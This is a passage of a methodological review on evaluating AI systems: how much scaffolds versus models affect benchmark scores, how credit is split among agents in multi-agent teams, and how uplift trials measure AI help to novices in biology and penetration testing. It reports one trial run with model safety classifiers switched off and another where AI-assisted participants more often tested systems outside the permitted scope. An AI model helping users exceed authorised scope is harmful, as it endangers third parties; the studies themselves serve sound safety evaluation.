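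Bulut checked such predictions by hiding runs from the analysis. On SWE-bench Verified, the equation's predictions were wrong by 7.4 points on average for 36 runs whose model and scaffold had each appeared in other runs, but never together. Using the average score of the same model's other runs gave an error of 7.2 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Bulut hid one run at a time, the equation's error was 4.1 points and the model average's was 4.9. The equation therefore predicts fairly well, but mostly because it knows the model, and information about the scaffold adds little. When only the model or only the scaffold had appeared before, the equation's error rose to about 11 points on both leaderboards.

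### Crossing models and scaffolds on purpose

Researchers can avoid the gaps in leaderboard data by running every model in every scaffold themselves. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* with three open-weight models and three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points and in logits.

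| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points | Spread in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 | 0.7 |

Differences between tasks account for 31.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded. The model accounts for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29% and the particular combination of the two for 0.36%. The rest comes from how particular runs went on particular tasks. Of the variation due to the model, the scaffold and their combination, the model accounts for 80%, the scaffold for 9% and the combination for 11%, which is close to Bulut's split for the SWE-bench core. The scaffold had a larger effect on how many tokens (pieces of text) were used than on success. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

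*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* reports an even smaller effect from the scaffold. Its test suite, Corral, ran three models in two scaffolds on problems from eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying ions in a solution. In a statistical analysis of what predicted success, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. But both scaffolds were simple loops that passed the model's commands to the tools and returned the results. The 1.5% shows that the choice between these two loops made little difference, which isn't enough to support the paper's broader claim that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the agents' poor reasoning.

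Repeated runs let researchers separate the pair effect from luck. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, the model-scaffold pair for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. Some of the pair's 12% is also luck, because averaging three runs doesn't remove all of it. Luck of the size they observed would by itself produce a pair share of about 6%.

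The results look very different for finding software vulnerabilities. In a test from *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives the source code of a real program and must write an input that makes the program take a particular branch deep in the code. A checker tells the agent how close each attempt came. The next table shows the percentage of 60 such tasks that each of five models passed in different scaffolds, excluding runs without a valid score.

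| Model | Terminus 2 | Maker's own scaffold | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.7 | not tested | 35.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7 | not tested | 23.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.0 | not tested | 41.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.0 | 13.3 | 30.0 |

Kimi-K2.6 passed 3.7% of the tasks in the Terminus 2 scaffold, 16.7% in Kimi Code, which its own maker built, and 35.0% in Claude Code, which a competitor built. Shi and colleagues highlight the gap between the first two results, but the gap between Terminus 2 and Claude Code is larger. A tester who used only Terminus 2 would have concluded that Kimi-K2.6 can hardly do these tasks.

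The scaffold accounts for 78% of the variation among the ten scores for Terminus 2 and Claude Code, and the model for 17%, leaving 5%. This is almost the reverse of what Bulut found on the programming leaderboards. The exact shares mean little because there were only two scaffolds and one attempt per task, but every model scored at least 14 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus 2.

### Why the scaffold matters more in some tests

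Part of the disagreement comes from the scale used to measure the spread. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3's spread is much smaller than Inkling's in points (1.7 against 7.5) but nearly as large in logits (0.6 against 0.7). Kimi K3 solves almost every task, so even a considerably better scaffold could add only a few. The estimate for Kimi K3 is rough because its spread comes from just 11 of the 642 tasks. Still, a benchmark that strong models have almost solved is poorly suited to measuring scaffold effects.

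How much each part of a scaffold matters also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues built a scaffold whose parts they could switch off one at a time. One part summarises the earlier history when a run grows too long for the model's input limit. Without it, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exceeded that limit in 67 of 72 runs on long browser tasks, and its score on them fell from 0.44 to about 0.05. Its score on short clinical calculations hardly changed, so a leaderboard of short tasks would not show that this part matters.

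Scaffolds can also differ in how often they produce an answer. Wang and colleagues compared scaffolds for each of five models on two kinds of task. In nine of the ten comparisons, the scaffolds differed more in how often they answered than in how good their answers were on questions that every scaffold answered. One scaffold, ZeroClaw, ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so scores like this are a poor measure of the model's medical knowledge.

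A single mismatch between a model and a scaffold can dominate the pair effects. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks. The model accounted for 51% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 11%, and pair effects and luck together for 38%. Leaving out one small model, Qwen3.8-27B, changes these shares to 71%, 11% and 17%. That model scored 65.1 in the scaffold OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. In Goose it kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models used the command line. Yao and colleagues found such calls on 33 of the 261 tasks they inspected, so the missing tool explains only part of the gap. On other tasks the model worked out what to do but never wrote a plan or carried one out.

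A scaffold's quality also depends on the kind of work. Ge and colleagues estimated from Terminal-Bench 2.0 that Terminus 2 was slightly better than Claude Code, at −0.490 against −0.713 logits. In SWE-Test, Claude Code was far better. A model's sensitivity to scaffolds also varies between benchmarks. GLM-5.1 passed 23.3% of the SWE-Test tasks in one scaffold and 1.7% in another, but in *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long multilingual office work, GLM-5.1's success rate varied by less than one percentage point across scaffolds. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex.

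### Why a leaderboard split is not causal

Bulut and Liu et al. both say that their results don't show a scaffold's causal effect, because teams choose their models and scaffolds together. Suppose scaffold T is no better than any other, but the only teams that use it also spend weeks adjusting their prompts, which adds half a logit. The equation's estimate for T will be half a logit above average, but someone who downloads T and runs it with default settings won't get that half logit.

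Each model in the connected core has run in several scaffolds, but this doesn't solve the problem, because developers still chose those scaffolds, adjusted them and decided which results to submit. If a team tunes its scaffold to one company's models and reports only runs with those models, the scaffold effect will include an advantage that disappears with any other model. Submission dates also matter because developers keep improving a scaffold under the same name. EPAM's three results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by 116 tasks, more than the gap between many pairs of scaffolds.

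Experiments such as Dan and colleagues' avoid these problems because the same researchers ran every combination on the same tasks. Dan and colleagues found that replacing OpenCode with Pi lowered Inkling's score by 7.5 points. The percentages in their split still depend on which three models and three scaffolds they chose, so the effect of a particular replacement is usually more useful.

Leaderboard organisers could get most of the benefit without testing every combination. Bulut recommends running every new model in one reference scaffold, and a few strong models in every new scaffold. With 20 models and 10 scaffolds, testing every combination takes 200 runs. Testing all 20 models in the reference scaffold and three of them in the other nine takes 47 (20 + 27). Running each of those pairs twice would take 94 runs and allow an estimate of how much scores vary by chance, which a single run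 per pair can't separate from the effect of combining a particular model and scaffold.

This plan would measure pair effects only for the three models that run in every scaffold. For any other model, predictions for a new scaffold would still rely on the sum rule. Bulut advises users to test a model in the scaffold they plan to use, as do Liu and colleagues.

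## Experiments that remove or replace one member

An experimenter can measure what one member adds to a team by removing that member, giving the rest of the team the same tasks and subtracting the new score from the old one. AI researchers call this "leave-one-out" or "ablation". Unlike leaderboard data, it shows how a particular team does without one of its members, so it gives that member's marginal contribution without any assumption about how abilities combine.

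The contributions need not add up to the team's score. In the running example, A solves 40% of tasks alone, B solves 30%, and the two solve 80% together, so A's contribution is 50 points and B's is 40, for a total of 90. The total can also be lower than the team's score. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of three agents that all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged, so each gets a contribution of 0.

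Small contributions take many tasks to measure because chance affects both scores. Suppose a team's true success rate is 80% with a member and 75% without it. If each version of the team gets its own random sample of tasks, each needs about 560 tasks for the 5-point difference to be twice its standard error. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces that number.

### A fair division of the score

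The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides the team's whole score among its members. It credits each member with the points that member adds when the team is assembled one member at a time. Those points depend on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages them over every possible order.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 40 | 40 |
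| B, then A | 50 | 30 |
| Average | 45 | 35 |

For a team of n members, the value of member i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of members in the group, and v is a group's score. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. For A there are two such groups, the empty one and B alone, and the fraction is 1/2 for both. A's value is therefore 1/2 × (40 − 0) + 1/2 × (80 − 30) = 45.

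Four conditions single out this rule:

- The shares add up to the team's score.
- Two members that would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- A member that never changes any group's score gets nothing.
- If a test has two parts, a member's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the parts.

Leave-one-out violates the first condition, and splitting the score equally violates the third. The Shapley value is "fair" in the sense that it meets all four, which makes it suitable for dividing a payment. *Shapley-Coop* (2025), for example, uses the two-member version to set compensation between agents that each pursue their own reward.

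Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose using Shapley values as a training reward and argue that an agent that duplicates another's work would earn almost nothing. But in the example of three identical agents, each gets 14/3 points, although the team needs only one of them.

A Shapley value also doesn't predict how a member would do with other partners. If A works with the stronger helper from the first section, to which it adds only 3 points, A's share falls from 45 to (40 + 3)/2 = 21.5. Other changes to the team can also change Shapley values. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents of three sizes compete for tasks by proposing strategies. Giving them a shared memory lowered the largest agent's Shapley value and generally raised those of the two smaller ones.

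Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that if members interact, no formula that gives each member a single fixed value can account for the score of every group. For example, A's value would have to be 40 to match its solo score but 50 to match what it adds to B.

### The cost of running every group

A team of n members contains 2ⁿ possible groups, counting the empty one, which means 8 groups for three members, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. One shortcut is to average over a random sample of joining orders, which is correct on average but adds noise. Leave-one-out requires the least testing, using only the full team and the n teams with one member missing.

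In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared leave-one-out with the full Shapley calculation on teams of four to six agents running on GPT-5.4. The two methods ranked the agents similarly, with average correlations between 0.66 and 0.82 depending on the kind of change, and leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. Some of this agreement is easy to achieve, because both methods rank an agent first if the team can't work without it. Leave-one-out is good at finding such an agent but poor at comparing agents that can cover for each other. On WorkBench, a test of office tasks, two agents had the same role. Leave-one-out gave most agents almost no credit there, and its correlation with the Shapley ranking was only 0.10 to 0.50.

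### What takes the member's place

"Without A" can mean several things. The next table extends the running example. Its second row assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that B can check its answers, so two independent tries solve 1 − 0.7² = 51% of them. The scores in the last two rows are invented.

| What takes A's place | Team's score | A's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 50 points |
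| A second try by B | 51% | 29 points |
| A weaker model | 60% | 20 points |
| A stronger model | 85% | −5 points |

Which row to use depends on what would happen without A. The first row applies if B would otherwise work alone, and the third applies if last year's model would take A's place.

Deleting an agent also removes its job, so a team may fail without the agent that hands out the work, however poorly that agent does it. Replacing the agent's model keeps the job and changes only who does it. Lu and colleagues tried both in PlanCraft, a planning test set in Minecraft, and measured how evenly credit was spread among the agents, from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same). In teams with a central coordinator, the score was 0.58 for deletion and 0.93 for replacement with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. When the agents worked independently, the scores were almost equal (0.72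 and 0.71), as one would expect if the deletion results had mainly reflected the coordinator's position. In a similar test, *Agent That Matters* found that the Product Manager in the software team MetaGPT was a "veto player", while the QA Engineer contributed little or did harm. Such results reflect the team's organisation more than the skill of the model in each role.

Replacing an agent with a different model can improve the team. On WorkBench, Lu and colleagues raised the team's success by 1.5 to 6.5 points when they put GPT-OSS-120B in place of the one to three GPT-5.4 agents that had ranked highest for replacement. They chose the agents on one set of tasks and measured the gain on another, so the gain didn't come from how they chose the agents.

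The effect of replacing an agent also depends on what the test measures. In a team of medical agents, Lu and colleagues found that replacing the model behind the Specialist slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the score for ethical reasoning by 0.06. Replacing three agents raised the ethics score by 4 points without lowering accuracy, whereas deleting three agents lowered it by 4.6.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, use replacement to evaluate models. They divide an agent into four parts, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and start with a small model, Llama3-8b-instruct, in all four. They put the tested model into every combination of parts, which takes 2⁴ = 16 versions of the agent, and calculate a Shapley value for each part. Because the starting agent already solves some tasks, these values divide only the improvement over that agent among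 the four parts. A starting model that was better at planning would lower the tested model's Shapley value for planning.

Lu and colleagues found it unreliable to ask a language model to imagine the team without a member, although this would take fewer resources than running the experiment. In PlanCraft, the imagined outcome differed from the real one in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because the model predicted a success that didn't happen. GPT-5.4 was no better at predicting outcomes than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

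### Masking part of a finished run

Researchers can also change only one member's part in a run and keep the rest. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) does this in a training method called SHARP. A planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers carry them out with tools such as web search. After the run, SHARP masks one worker's part and checks whether the final answer is correct without it. The worker gets a credit of 1 if masking turns a correct answer into a wrong one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if correctness doesn't change.

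SHARP tests only the removal of one worker at a time, so it is a form of leave-one-out, although its name describes it as based on Shapley values. It doesn't remove the planner, whose credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. Masking a worker may understate its contribution, because messages that others wrote after reading its work can still contain what it found.

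SHARP adds these credits to a reward for the team's result and another for valid use of tools. With the small model Qwen3-8B, it averaged 32.56 on four question-answering tests, compared with 30.81 for the best rival method. The share of worker calls with negative credit fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share with positive credit rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. The other 83% or so had zero credit. Some of those were probably useless, but two workers that found the same fact would also each get zero.

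### Replaying a run with one message changed

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) let the rest of the team react to the change. Their method, C3, saves a run just before an agent writes a message and has the agent write several alternatives. The later agents then finish the run several times from each alternative. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the other alternatives. If four alternatives succeed in 4, 2, 2 and 0 of their four continuations, the first has a credit of 1 − (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.67, and the last has −0.67.

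Replacing an agent's message measures the value of what the agent wrote, while deletion measures the value of having the agent there at all. These values can differ a lot. Chen and colleagues gave a chain of three agents 150 mathematics questions and emptied the first agent's message. Even on the 52 questions where the choice of message seemed to matter most, the empty message lowered success by only 2 points on average.

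A replay is valid only if it restores everything that affects the rest of the run, including stored memories, tool results and decisions about who acts next. Random events can be redrawn, but this adds noise. Restoring the conversation text doesn't undo changes an agent has made to a live website.

Chen and colleagues call C3's credits "exact", meaning that the only error is chance, but chance can still outweigh everything else. To measure its effect, they gave each of four alternatives four continuations, split the continuations into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. They tested the first message in six kinds of team, all running on the small model Qwen3-4B. They reported the agreement between the halves as a reliability, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

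| Team | Messages per run | Reliability | Real variance between messages | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 2 agents | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 2 agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Chain of 3 agents | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Chain of 5 agents | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Chain of 10 agents | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

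The reliabilities closely follow a simple formula:

reliability = real variance / (real variance + 2 × noise variance)

The noise counts twice because each half contains only half the continuations. From the shortest chain to the longest, the noise roughly doubles, while the real variance falls by a factor of about 25. The first agent in the longest chain only restates the problem, so it makes little difference which restatement the others receive. To be as reliable as the chain of two, that chain would need roughly 100 continuations in each half instead of 2, by the same formula.

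For the chain of two, Chen and colleagues also checked the credits against a separate set of 16 continuations per message. C3's ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference, close to the correlation of 0.73 between two such references. A model trained to predict the results without running them reached only 0.29. This is good evidence that replay assigns credit more accurately than prediction, but the chain of two was also the team with the most reliable credits.

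### Credit from a single run

Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns. A language model processes the record of one run and identifies which statements support each part of the final answer and which agent produced them. Their method uses this to determine which groups of agents would have been enough, then calculates Shapley values. In one of their examples, a diagnosis worth 10 points is supported by agents A and B together or by agent C alone. C gets the credit unless A and B both join before it, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so C receives 6.67 points and A and B receive 1.67 each.

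They tested the method on 50 medical questions with teams of three agents. Its rankings correlated at 0.81 with those from exact Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out, and it needed 85.7% fewer model calls. However, the three agents worked on separate parts of each question and never read each other's answers, so the test shows that the method can identify which agent covered which part of an answer, which is easier than tracing influence through a conversation. With four agents, the correlation fell to 0.67.

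In four further workflows where agents did build on each other's work, Jiang and colleagues compared their value for each agent with the damage from removing it, and found an average correlation of 0.81. They also found that some agents contributed little content but could make the whole system fail if they failed. A record of a successful run is weak evidence of that kind of importance, because it doesn't show what the team would have done if something had gone wrong.

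### Measuring ability instead of training a team

Researchers built most of these methods to train or debug teams, and measuring a system's ability requires a different comparison. SHARP and C3 help identify which behaviour to encourage during training, and Jiang and colleagues try to explain how a workflow produced its answer.

C3 compares an agent's message with other messages from the same agent, so the credits average zero no matter how good the agent is. Suppose a team uses the first agent's answer 80% of the time and another agent's answer otherwise. If the first agent is right 90% of the time, a right answer gets a credit of 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08 and a wrong one gets −0.72, which average to zero over all its answers. If it is right half the time, the credits are 0.4 and −0.4, which also average to zero. Ben-Gal and Tong show that such comparisons are valid for training, but a tester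 can't use them to determine which agent is better.

To measure ability, testers would have to compare every system with the same outside reference model. They could save a run just before the tested member's first turn, let the system take all of that member's turns from there, and repeat this with the reference model. If the tasks and partners are the same, the difference in success shows how much better or worse the system is than the reference model in that role. The system takes every turn because replacing a single message would test only one decision, not how the system recovers from its own mistakes.

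The result would still depend on the reference model and the partners. To put the system on an ability scale, testers need the reference model's own results on tasks of known difficulty. To average out pair effects, they need several sets of partners. They also need more than one model in the test. SHARP's planner and workers are all the same model with different instructions, so a difference in their credits reflects their roles, not underlying ability.

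The tested role must also affect the result. In the chain of ten agents, a strong model and a weak one might both restate the problem well enough for the others to solve it, and the two models would then get the same score.

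## Trials of people working with and without an AI system

An experimenter can't simply have the same person do a task with an AI system and then again without it, because the person remembers the first attempt. Evaluators therefore usually run an uplift trial, a kind of randomized controlled trial, in which they randomly assign people to two groups. One group does the tasks with the AI system, and the other does them without it, using ordinary web search, for example. The difference between the groups' average results is the system's uplift.

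Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the AI system. The trial measures the average gain for people like these on these tasks, compared with what the control group used, but not the system's own ability. If B in the running example were a person, a trial would find A's uplift of 50 points but not its solo score of 40%. A system with a lower solo score could produce the same uplift if it explained its answers better.

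The trial also measures the effect of having access to a system, which can differ from the effect of using it. If half the people never open the system and the other half gain 20 points from it, the uplift is 10 points.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work that matters for biosecurity. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. They worked alone, without a teacher or written protocols. A group of 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before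 being randomly assigned to a group, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main preregistered outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

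In percentage points, the difference is −1.4, with a standard 95% interval from about −10 to +7. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 points, well outside that interval. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not help novices as much as experts expected, but it can't show whether they doubled a small chance of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, at the lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

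Partial progress gives some sign that AI helped. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test would be.

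Either the models gave poor advice or the participants couldn't use good advice, and the success rates alone don't show which. METR (2026), a research organisation that employs one of the trial's authors, makes the same point and warns that a trial may underestimate a model if participants are slow to learn how to use it. Some evidence points to the participants. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

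Other evidence suggests that the models limited how much participants gained from AI. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from one of the core tasks. The task began with a planning step that needed only a computer, and the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed it. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them went on to use materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12/29), rather than 21% (12/56). Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The same people might therefore gain more from AI in a new trial, even if their skills had not improved.

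### Ratios for uplift and synergy

A third condition, in which the AI system does the tasks alone, helps to separate these explanations. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend including it in every trial and propose two ratios:

U = score of people with AI / score of people alone

S = score of people with AI / the higher of the two solo scores

U measures uplift, and S measures synergy against the best-member rule. Suppose novices solve 5% of the tasks alone, the AI system solves 60% alone, and novices with the system solve 30%. Then U = 30/5 = 6 and S = 30/60 = 0.5. The system makes novices six times as successful, but a tester who reported only U would miss that they could double their success rate, and raise U to 12, by submitting the system's answers, with no improvement in the system itself.

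In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some problems. Access to several AI models raised accuracy from about 5% to about 17%, so U was about 3.4. The paper describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the ratio of the odds of success, not of the accuracies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) repeats it as an "accuracy uplift" in a table of such studies.

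On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3% and the models alone scored 49.2%, so S was 0.51. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions, novices with AI outscored the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%. When people can choose among several models, S also depends on which model represents "AI alone". On a third test, novices with AI scored 41.3% and the average model scored 41.1%, so S was almost exactly 1, but using the best model's score would lower it.

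A cybersecurity trial shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). They paired participants by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours on an identical test network and earned points for each weakness they demonstrated. Participants averaged 65.95 points with the agent and 26.75 without it, while the agent alone scored 76, so U was 2.5 and S was 0.87.

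However, 13 of the 20 people with AI found a weakness in the internal part of the network, which outsiders can't reach directly. Only 3 of the 20 without AI did so, and the agent alone did not get in. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that collaboration makes deeper attacks possible, but they report only one run of the agent by itself, and more runs might have succeeded. Fifteen people with AI also broke the rules by testing systems outside the permitted area, compared with two without AI, and the score did not account for this.

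Vaccaro and colleagues argue that U allows comparisons between very different tasks because it has no units. But the highest possible U depends on how well people do without AI. If they solve 5% of tasks, U can reach 20, whereas if they solve 30%, it can't exceed 3.3. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial should be able to detect. A trial with a 30% baseline could not find such an effect, even if AI enabled every participant to solve every task.

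U is also unstable when few people succeed alone. If one fewer person in Hong and colleagues' internet group had finished the core tasks, U would have been 0.99 instead of 0.79. When nobody succeeds alone, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that AI has given people a new capability. In a small trial, an infinite U may only mean that people rarely succeed alone. If 0 of 20 people succeed, the true success rate could be as high as 14%. Researchers should therefore report the success rates along with any ratio.

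### Baselines, skill levels and standards of proof

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts rules from medicine, psychology and other fields into 33 guidelines. It also notes that the word "uplift" has no settled meaning. Some organisations use it for any improvement people get from AI, and others use it only for help with causing harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model to the next.

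The baseline can determine whether a trial finds any uplift. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, both groups received a published paper describing the method they needed. The group without AI scored 58.2% and the group with AI 53.4%, so the usual advantage of having AI disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper had already given the group without AI most of the help that AI would have provided. A trial that gives participants a good document therefore measures a different kind of uplift from one that leaves them to find it themselves.

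Secret use of AI in the comparison group would make the uplift look smaller than it is. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions. AI use in the comparison group is becoming harder to prevent because search engines now include AI answers, which Hong and colleagues had to block.

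The guidelines also recommend that researchers define participants' skill, both in the subject and in using AI, because a result for novices may not hold for experts. Each kind of skill can partly substitute for the other. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a hacking contest in which people who knew little about such contests but a lot about AI achieved competitive scores, while people with moderate contest experience who were new to AI solved few challenges. These groups were not random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

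Finally, researchers should keep the AI system the same throughout a trial. Hong and colleagues added new models on days 28 and 35, and participants could switch freely between companies' models. This is realistic and suits the question of whether AI in general helps novices. But the result reflects a changing set of models, so nobody can tell how much any one of them contributed.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a different standard of evidence for uplift from the one in the guidelines. The guidelines set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, to avoid false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues would keep the usual 0.05 and require a 95% chance of detecting an effect of concern, because they consider overlooking a dangerous system worse than wrongly suspecting a safe one. A trial can meet both standards, but it would need about 50% more people than one that met only Vaccaro and colleagues'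 standard.

A non-significant result doesn't show that a system is safe under either standard. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the largest acceptable uplift in advance and then testing whether the true uplift is below it. Hong and colleagues' main result would pass this test if the limit were 15 points, but not if it were 3.

### How a large gap in ability becomes a small gap in uplift

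Two AI systems can perform very differently alone and still help people by similar amounts. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two older models. The data came from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which found that a model's accuracy when it worked alone did not predict how accurate people would be with its help.

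People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o alone scored 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 39%, a gap of 32 points. But GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama raised it by 16, a gap of only 8. (In the 2025 version of the paper, Riedl and Weidmann estimated gains of 29 and 23 points, a gap of 6.) The intervals for the two newer estimates overlap, so the data don't clearly show that GPT-4o helped more.

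Much of this shrinkage is what simple arithmetic predicts. An AI system can raise the score only on questions that the person would otherwise get wrong. If the person and the system make independent attempts and always recognise a correct answer, then

uplift = (1 − person's solo score) × system's solo score

This predicts an uplift of 0.445 × 71, or 32 points, for GPT-4o and 0.445 × 39, or 17 points, for Llama. The predicted gap between the models therefore shrinks from 32 points to 14, even if people use both models well. The actual gain with Llama was close to the prediction, but the gain with GPT-4o was 8 points lower than predicted. People may have rejected some of GPT-4o's correct answers, or GPT-4o may have been right mostly on questions that people could already answer.

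The next table adds the estimated gains to people's solo score to give approximate results for people with each model.

| Model | People alone | AI alone | Together | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.5% | 71% | 79.5% | 1.43 | 1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 39% | 71.5% | 1.29 | 1.29 |

S is higher for Llama, although GPT-4o is better alone and people scored higher with it. The reason is that a stronger AI system raises the score that the pair has to beat. S can show whether people and a system work well together, but testers shouldn't use it to rank systems. (Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" for the gain over people alone, which is uplift.)

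The same study shows that uplift depends on who takes part. Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory to estimate two abilities for each person, one for solving problems alone and one for solving them with AI, adjusting for question difficulty. This model predicted answers held back from the analysis better than a model with a single ability per person. Among the people with the most solo answers, the two abilities correlated at 0.64, so solo ability explains about 41% (0.64²) of the variance in ability with AI. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the AI had and lacked tended to do better when working with it, but not when working alone.

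People who were weaker when working alone gained the most, and AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak participants by about 59%. A trial that recruits weaker participants can therefore show more uplift from the same system. When two systems have different users, a statistical model that estimates each person's abilities can correct for this, but the comparison is then of how much each system helps, not what either can do alone.

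The form of the help may matter too. Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to a second dataset, in which 1,621 people judged pieces of text or answered logic questions. Some of them saw an AI recommendation with an explanation but couldn't reply to it. When the AI was wrong, these people did worse than those working without it. People who conversed with GPT-4o or Llama, by contrast, improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that conversation caused the difference in results.

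### Practice and feedback

Earlier research on people working with AI was less encouraging. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. Most of the older systems in these studies gave advice that people could accept or reject, so the results may not apply to today's agents.

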